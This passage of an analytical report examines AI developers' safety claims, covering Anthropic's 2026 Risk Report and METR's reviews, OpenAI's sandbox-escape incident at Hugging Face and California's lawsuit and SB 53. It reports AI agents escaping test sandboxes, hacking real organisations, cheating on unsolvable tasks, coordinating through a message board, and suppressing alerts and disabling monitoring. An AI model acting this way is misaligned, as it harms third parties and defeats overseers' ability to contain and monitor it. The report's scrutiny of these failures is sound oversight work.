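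However, Google still infers safety from a lack of ability when a model is below all of the framework's thresholds. It treats the risk as acceptable because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The coding assistant in the outage scenario could be such a model. Google says its other safety practices address risks outside the framework, and those practices may cover this kind of mistake.

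Arguments that a model is unable to scheme may not hold for long. DeepMind limited its argument to immediate successor models within four months. The April reviewers point out that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and that developers are working to improve some of them because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will no longer work for the most capable models, and cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent displayed stealth and situational awareness.

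## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its outside reviews

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are much larger than DeepMind's safety case, which made one broad claim about one model. They cover the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models, including some it has never released. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14, 2026. Its 186 pages consist largely of scoped claims, which Anthropic grades with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". METR reviewed two sections after reading a private version, so outsiders can compare some of what Anthropic told the public with what it told its reviewers.

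### Ratings and limits

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, counts four threat models. One is about misaligned models causing a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, and another is about AI automating research and development (R&D). The other two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering new kinds of weapon and the other covering known kinds.

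Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It also rated the R&D risk "low", but according to ai.rud.is it did so with less conviction than before, partly because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure.

Someone who saw only the word "low" could easily be reassured without realizing that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk. The press seems to have noticed the increase. Most coverage led with the misalignment rating, and Benzinga reported the increase in its headline, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

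Every rating describes the situation on what Anthropic calls the *coverage date*, July 15, 2026, a month before publication. The misalignment argument is mainly about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, so the public cannot test it. Anthropic also lists considerations outside the scope of the misalignment section, and it redacted parts of the public version.

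### The argument for "low"

Anthropic supports the misalignment rating with eight main claims.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" |
| 3. Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about | "Very unlikely" |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | "Low" |
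| 5. Catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 would be mitigated | "Likely" |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 would be mitigated | "Somewhat likely" |
| 7. Threat modeling | "Sufficient" |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | "Low" |

*Covert capabilities* are roughly what DeepMind called stealth, and *pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behavior almost everywhere.

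This is a big improvement on "could not cause severe harm". Anthropic distinguishes between what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and what the company could stop, so a critic can accept one claim and reject another. The grades also vary in believable ways. For example, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would mitigate catastrophic harm from customers' use of a model, though it thinks such harm is less likely than harm from use inside the company. It also lists four limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

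But graded words are hard to combine. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It grades two of the four "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely", yet concludes that hidden pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This can be sound reasoning, because if each of the four halves the odds of misalignment and they are independent, they cut the odds by a factor of 16. If they share a weakness, the reduction could be much smaller. For example, if a model recognizes tests, the alignment tests are less informative, and if earlier models did too, so is Anthropic's experience with them.

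Claim 7 matters most for the objection that developers choose their own threat models, because the rest of the argument depends on Anthropic having thought of the right dangers. Anthropic spends about nine pages on claim 1, two on claim 7 and less than one on claim 6, which covers the last defense against the worst kind of misalignment. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the report gives readers little information about what Anthropic might have overlooked.

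Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. The review may catch errors, but it is a weak check on this risk, since a model hiding its aims would have good reason to approve.

### METR agrees, for a different reason

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

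They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a serious criticism of any rating. Suppose Anthropic's process would give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. A "low" rating should then raise a reader's odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.6.

The reason for the agreement matters because capabilities change faster than the other parts of the argument. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 2% chance a model has hidden misalignment and a 10% chance it can do serious harm covertly. A model that is good at hiding will usually get past the monitoring too, so suppose the safeguards would fail 90% of the time if both were true. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18%. If the next model is 80% likely to have the covert abilities, the risk rises eightfold to 1.44%, even though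 its alignment and the monitoring are no worse.

The public report supports its rating with three claims, that capabilities are weak, alignment is good and safeguards work. If METR is right, the rating depends mostly on weak capabilities. That doesn't change the rating, but a reader who knew it would expect the rating to go out of date much sooner. DeepMind's argument about scheming had the same weakness, but DeepMind said openly that it relied on inability.

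METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the rating, because METR's agreement did not depend much on monitoring, but they did weaken claims 5 and 6. Public readers could learn this only from METR, and they still can't judge the examples themselves.

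Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It used neither right, but if it had vetoed publication, readers might never have learned that there was a review. METR changed some wording and improved a method after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

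### Cyberattacks, coverage dates and a missing filter

None of the report's four threat models covers people using AI for cyberattacks. The omission is surprising because Anthropic takes that danger seriously enough to put special safeguards on its generally available models. Anthropic says the report focuses on catastrophic risks and prioritizes the threat models it covers. It also publishes cyber results elsewhere, such as in the system card for Fable 5.1. That is a fair defense of Anthropic's disclosure as a whole, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a document called "Risk Report" as a summary of the main risks.

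Hacking by a misaligned model would still fall under the misalignment threat model. Evidence about this appeared on August 4, ten days before Anthropic published its report, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains what happened. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

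Mythos 5 is one of the two models at the center of the misalignment argument, so the incident was directly relevant to the rating. But AISI's account of it came out after July 15, and a rating as of July 15 doesn't have to reflect it. There is a good case for a cutoff date, since a company can't finish a 186-page argument if the evidence keeps changing, and an explicit date at least lets readers look for later news. Anthropic investigated the incident and published its assessment in October alongside an independent report. Still, someone who read "low" on August 14 would naturally have taken it as Anthropic's view that day.

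A related case shows that "as of July 15" is ambiguous. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, well before the coverage date, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The coverage date therefore limits the report to what Anthropic knew by then, as well as to what had happened, and only Anthropic was in a position to notice a gap between the two.

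Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, using AI agents to save time, but missed the set that contained the January incident. Staff came across that set while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

In all four incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about everyday use. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents do little to weaken claim 1, about covert capabilities. They are stronger evidence against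 the claim that harm from known misalignment is low, and against Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring, since a break-in during one of its own tests went unnoticed for about seven months.

The report also disclosed a mistake that Anthropic had found in its own safeguards. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million conversations, or roughly 400,000 a day.

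Anthropic says it had not noticed the gap earlier. When it did, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The gap doesn't show that any contractor tried to make a weapon, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But Anthropic had been relying on its safeguards since May 2025, and this one did not cover a whole group of users for nearly a year.

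The February report appeared while the filters were still off. Its authors apparently believed what they wrote, so this was not paltering, and more careful wording would not have fixed the error. A narrow claim about a safeguard can be precise and sincere but still wrong if nobody has checked that the safeguard is on everywhere.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The other dispute is over one sentence about AI speeding up AI research. Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

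| Source | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Private report, further on | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation for one leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and the private report even gives a reason to think the true figure was further below 2. But the public wasn't told how uncertain that guess was. Benzinga reported that Anthropic "does not yet believe" that its work is moving twice as fast. That is literally consistent with thinking there is a 40% chance it is, but people who say they don't believe something usually mean they believe it is false.

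A best estimate below 2 can leave a substantial chance that the true factor is above 2. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97 and it was 80% sure the true factor was between 1.5 and 2.6. If errors in either direction are equally likely in percentage terms, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is about 47%. If Anthropic lowered its best estimate to 1.85 because it suspected 1.97 was too high, the chance would still be about 36%. In either case, a company could truthfully write "not yet by a factor of 2".

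Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, even though "roughly two" is vaguer, because the evidence could not show that the figure was below two. The figure of 1.97 also should not be taken too seriously, since it comes from one indicator and its uncertainty is far larger than 0.01.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the automation of AI R&D, which the company had updated since its previous report. Someone who reads "not yet" will assume that the company is still some distance from that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning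 threshold.

These two judgments are compatible. An early warning threshold should be crossed before a disaster is likely, just as a car's fuel light comes on while there is still enough fuel to reach a gas station. But the warning is useful only if people hear about it, and a driver who learns only that the tank is "not yet" empty may not look for a gas station. If models help build their successors, the time between generations may shrink, leaving outsiders less time to find out what a company has and respond.

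The strongest kind of evidence for relocation is an important omission that an outside reviewer reveals, and this case comes close. It falls short because Anthropic left out its own doubts rather than a test result, and knowing about those doubts would not have changed a reader's view of catastrophic risk in July. It would have changed the reader's view of the threshold, which is what the sentence was about.

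### METR's own estimate

METR's review was part of a larger investigation, described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, a small METR team examined records including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 people. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

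Most of the team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa give the figures behind the conclusion.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Judgment of most of the team | About 2 times the old pace, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them |
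| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Informal staff polls on how much faster people work with AI | About 12 |

The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR published the range, but a company could therefore have used the same data to publish only 1.1 to look cautious, or only 2.9 to impress investors, without making a false statement.

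The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting change in that rate look more likely. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.) The estimate may be too high, though, because Anthropic went through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger.

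A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. One employee told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. That is a real gain, but it doesn't mean that the company's models are improving 12 times as fast, which the polls didn't measure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

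METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" are also different quantities, although they sound contradictory. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase in pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI.

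If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.2, so the help multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. This leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect could well be larger. But METR's main finding doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic's sentence was wrong, particularly since the finding is about October and the sentence was about July. The private report is much better evidence on that point.

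ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range of estimates. As with the reports on biological risk in 2025, leaving out the qualifiers made the news more alarming than the finding.

By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further than the review. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed. Anthropic's best guess from July seemed out of date less than three months after Anthropic published it.

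### The February report

METR had reached a similar verdict on the previous report. In February, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. In its May review, METR agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

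Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This small error changes the meaning, because the person who didn't answer may have been too busy, or may have had doubts and preferred not to record them.

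METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so contribute to the same danger, long before it could do all the work. Anthropic's February argument did not cover this partial speed-up. The August report did estimate it, possibly because of METR's criticism, although the factor-of-2 sentence misled people about the result.

METR agreed with the February conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The conclusion was therefore true, but readers had no good reason to believe it when Anthropic published it. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint about the 2025 biology results.

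METR published two versions of this review, an original and one that accounts for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It recommends the original. The original is useful because readers of a corrected report would otherwise have trouble finding out what Anthropic first claimed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on private material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages Anthropic had redacted from another report.

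### Reasons for redacting

In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It gives the full text to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument, to technical staff more broadly and to some outside reviewers. In METR's investigation, the stated aim of the redactions was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

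Anthropic has good reasons, not all of them commercial, to redact details that could help competitors. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger. But the most convincing evidence that AI speeds up research would show how it does so, which is also what would help competitors most. Redacting whatever could help them therefore tends to remove the best evidence about acceleration and leave the weaker evidence, a problem that better wording cannot solve. Here, that left mostly the benchmark analysis, with its range from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

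METR tried to show readers what was missing. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing their contents. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

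METR also notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it, so seeing all of it would not have settled everything. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His statement about the speedup is vaguer than "not yet by a factor of 2", and it would have summarized the private report better.

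When a redaction is visible, readers at least know that something is missing, but not whether it is favorable or unfavorable. A reader of the August report could have guessed that the redacted examples of monitoring failures were no worse than the public ones, or that they were much worse. The outside reviews were valuable mainly because METR could say which guess was right.

Anthropic deserves a good deal of credit for making this scrutiny possible. It gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access", and it had to write down its claims in enough detail for anyone to compare two versions of them. A company that had published only "risk from our models is low" would have avoided nearly every criticism described here. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first skeptical of such reports but now welcomes them, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed alarming facts. His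 approval depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

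## OpenAI's statements about testing and California's lawsuit

Anthropic left its biological filters off for contractors by mistake, but developers also switch safeguards off on purpose. A filter that blocks dangerous answers would hide what a model can do, so testers often have to remove it to measure the model's abilities, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore be one that only the developer uses. The claim "Our model blocks attempts to hack other people's computers" can be true of the version customers use but false of the version being tested, which most readers will never think of.

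In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing without these safeguards broke into another company's systems. In November, California sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about its monitoring and test environments. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments with no direct connection to the internet, and could install software only through an internal service called Artifactory.

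The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere. They left each other messages on Artifactory, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. They also found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they guessed that Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, might hold the solutions.

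Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI agents used login credentials left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes. They also downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

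OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble well before then.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
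| July 5 | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet early on July 8. The monitoring tools raised alarms, but people decided the tests could continue. OpenAI could therefore have said truthfully throughout these weeks that it monitored its research systems for suspicious activity.

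### What California says OpenAI promised

California filed its suit on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from escaping and causing damage. It also alleges that OpenAI promised "constant oversight" of its experiments. According to the complaint, these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies, and went ahead despite evidence that its sandboxes could not hold the models.

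The introduction to the complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting them, so it is hard to judge how much the company promised. A promise of "monitoring" is much weaker than one of "constant oversight", and a defendant would argue that the difference matters.

Before the intrusion, OpenAI said in its post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of hacking ability, as quoted by the ABA Journal. OpenAI listed its defenses as access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls (limits on outgoing network traffic) and monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose "high" cybersecurity risk* (2025).

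OpenAI had some of each of these defenses in its research systems, so the list was literally true. But readers couldn't tell from it how strong the defenses were or where they applied. For example, according to OpenAI's report, the company had for some time used automated systems to monitor its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, but had focused on agents that write code for its staff and much less on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

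The statement about "high" levels is easier to prove false. If a company evaluates a model as though it might be very good at hacking, it should presumably use a sandbox that can contain such a model. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. If California proves that OpenAI already knew its sandboxes were inadequate, the statement was at least partly false. If OpenAI was mistaken about how capable its models had become, it made the statement sincerely but planned poorly.

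According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, calls for. Of the state's allegations, this one has the clearest written standard, and a court could compare the framework's text with what OpenAI did.

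### What OpenAI said afterward

OpenAI's statements after the intrusion are easier to check because it later published a detailed account of the same events. The first three statements below come from OpenAI's (2026) announcement and its updates, and the fourth is a heading in the technical report.

| Statement | Literally true? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment" (July 21) | Doubtful | Agents had been getting out since May |
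| Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (July 21) | Partly | Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before the alert |
| No models "planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face (July 28) | Yes, on OpenAI's account | A model already available to customers was involved |
| Hacking tests "were conducted in a secure environment" | Hard to defend | The agents' main route to the internet ran through that environment |

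"Highly isolated" is a matter of degree, so OpenAI could argue that few companies isolate their tests more strictly. But it used the phrase, in the present tense, to describe a sandbox that its models had just escaped. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the day before that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. On July 28, OpenAI used a narrower description, saying that the test environment did not provide "direct" internet access. That was accurate, but the models had escaped by an indirect route.

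OpenAI labelled its July 21 findings preliminary, and the people who wrote them may not have known about the events of May. OpenAI also disclosed the main gap without being asked, explaining that its "deployment safeguards were intentionally not enabled" because the aim was to measure hacking ability. If it had said this as plainly in December, readers would have known that the safeguards they had heard about did not cover its most dangerous tests.

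The July 28 statement about future releases is true but misleading. The update then describes the unreleased research model and how OpenAI had restricted access to it. Someone who read only that update would conclude that customers had never had access to any model involved. But GPT-5.6 Sol appears further down the page, in the original announcement. The technical report says that one agent running GPT-5.6 made a Hugging Face server execute code, and that another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

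The phrase "exploiting Hugging Face" also narrows the claim. On July 19, agents running another internal model broke into OpenAI's own research systems, using keys left over from the earlier attack. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI planned to release next, but the two had different later training. The July 28 statement remains true because these agents targeted OpenAI rather than Hugging Face.

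Accounts also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed the connection when contacted. On that account, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so the state's version seems wrong or at least incomplete. But OpenAI did so nine days after the break-in began, and the phrase "discovered this anomalous activity internally" makes the discovery sound much quicker than it was.

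Another reassurance in the technical report is easy to misread. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is useful for customers, who use the model that way, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not running with that setup. For a company whose systems might be attacked during the next research test, the same figure means that models can attack more than 100 times as often in research settings, where the public knows least about the safeguards.

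### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has not publicly disputed that it switched off safeguards for the test, so the case is likely to depend on what it promised and what it knew. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

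OpenAI's point about other companies is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't rebut the charge of deception. If every laboratory has trouble containing its models, a laboratory that told the public its containment was sound misled people even more. OpenAI may have a better answer for the court than it gave reporters.

California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI's report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one problem he worked on there was what would happen when models became good enough to cheat by attacking the systems around them. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event, but not necessarily that the people running ExploitGym expected it in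 July.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define losing control, and the figure is given without the total number of test runs. Eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face would be alarming, but 80 cases of an agent opening a forbidden web page, out of many millions of test runs, would be much less so. California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

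Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint also cites OpenAI's later admission that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

### Eight states and the Federal Trade Commission

Other suits against OpenAI concern the product customers use. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued the company under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more states sued in October. According to Boone's summary, they allege that ChatGPT harms children and misleads adults, with examples including unsafe medical advice, replies that feed paranoia, and guidance on suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court has decided these cases either.

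OpenAI's reply is literally true if ChatGPT has any such protections. A parent would want to know how often they fail, and for children of what age. The October suits show that a company can't avoid lawsuits by keeping its safety claims general, because the states are suing over both particular statements and the overall impression that ChatGPT is agreeable and caring.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A source in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a "broad probe." The agency has not accused any of the companies of deception. If it does, it can judge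 their statements by the net impression they leave.

### California's SB 53

California also has a law specifically for claims about advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) summarizes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

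SB 53 forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Because the law includes the word "misleading", it covers half-truths as well as falsehoods. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

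The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its filters screen every conversation and sincerely believes it, but has never checked. The statement was made in good faith, but a court might decide that it was unreasonable to make it without checking. The same question applies to Anthropic's February 2026 report, which the company published while its filters were off for contractors. The exception is sensible because without it, developers would risk a penalty for every honest estimate that turned out wrong. But if courts don't take the reasonableness condition seriously, a company could benefit from not looking too closely at its own safeguards.

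California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law has no exception for good faith and is not limited to catastrophes, so the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The penalty is $2,500 per violation against each defendant, so 400 violations would cost a defendant $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total will depend heavily on whether a court counts each statement as a violation or each person who relied on it.

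SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's emergency office within 15 days. According to KQED, the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify. The duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Reports of qualifying incidents go to the state, not to the public.

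The reporting rule has the same weakness as a scoped claim. Someone who hears that California makes AI companies report critical safety incidents will probably assume that this includes a model breaking into another company. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, writing that its focus on only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". The law he signed the next year can do that too, because if no reports arrive, the public can't tell whether there were no incidents or there were some that didn't meet the definition.

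### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The rule about frameworks led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as capable enough to contribute to serious cyberattacks. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without keeping the commitments in its own framework, and therefore of breaking SB 53. The accusation is not a finding by the state.

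OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for some models, so the dispute depends on which models those are. A developer has an advantage in such a dispute because it wrote the wording being interpreted. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for models that are "highly capable at hacking and able to work independently for long periods". If it builds a very good hacking model, it can avoid the safeguards by deciding that the model doesn't work independently for long enough. It can do this because its promise is more precise than "we will take extra care with dangerous models".

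On the other hand, the watchdog had something to complain about only because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing.

SB 53 makes developers keep their promises but largely lets them choose what to promise. A developer that worries about penalties can write a weaker framework next time. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, KQED reports. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to drop such promises, so the finding doesn't prove that the law caused the change. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. After the intrusion, OpenAI tightened its research sandboxes, paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls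 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Clearer claims, narrower claims or silence?

A company that has just faced a suit like California's could make its safety statements clearer, make them narrower, or publish none. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI listed four kinds of defense. It could have added, "We switch off the models' own safeguards when we test their hacking ability, and we rely on the sandbox to contain them." Or it could have said that the defenses protect "our released products".

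The clearer version would have helped OpenAI most in court, because it is hard to mislead people about a fact you have told them. It would also have led readers to ask whether the sandbox was good enough, and a company that asks this before publishing might find the flaw. This is the best argument that liability can make AI safer, not only statements about it more accurate.

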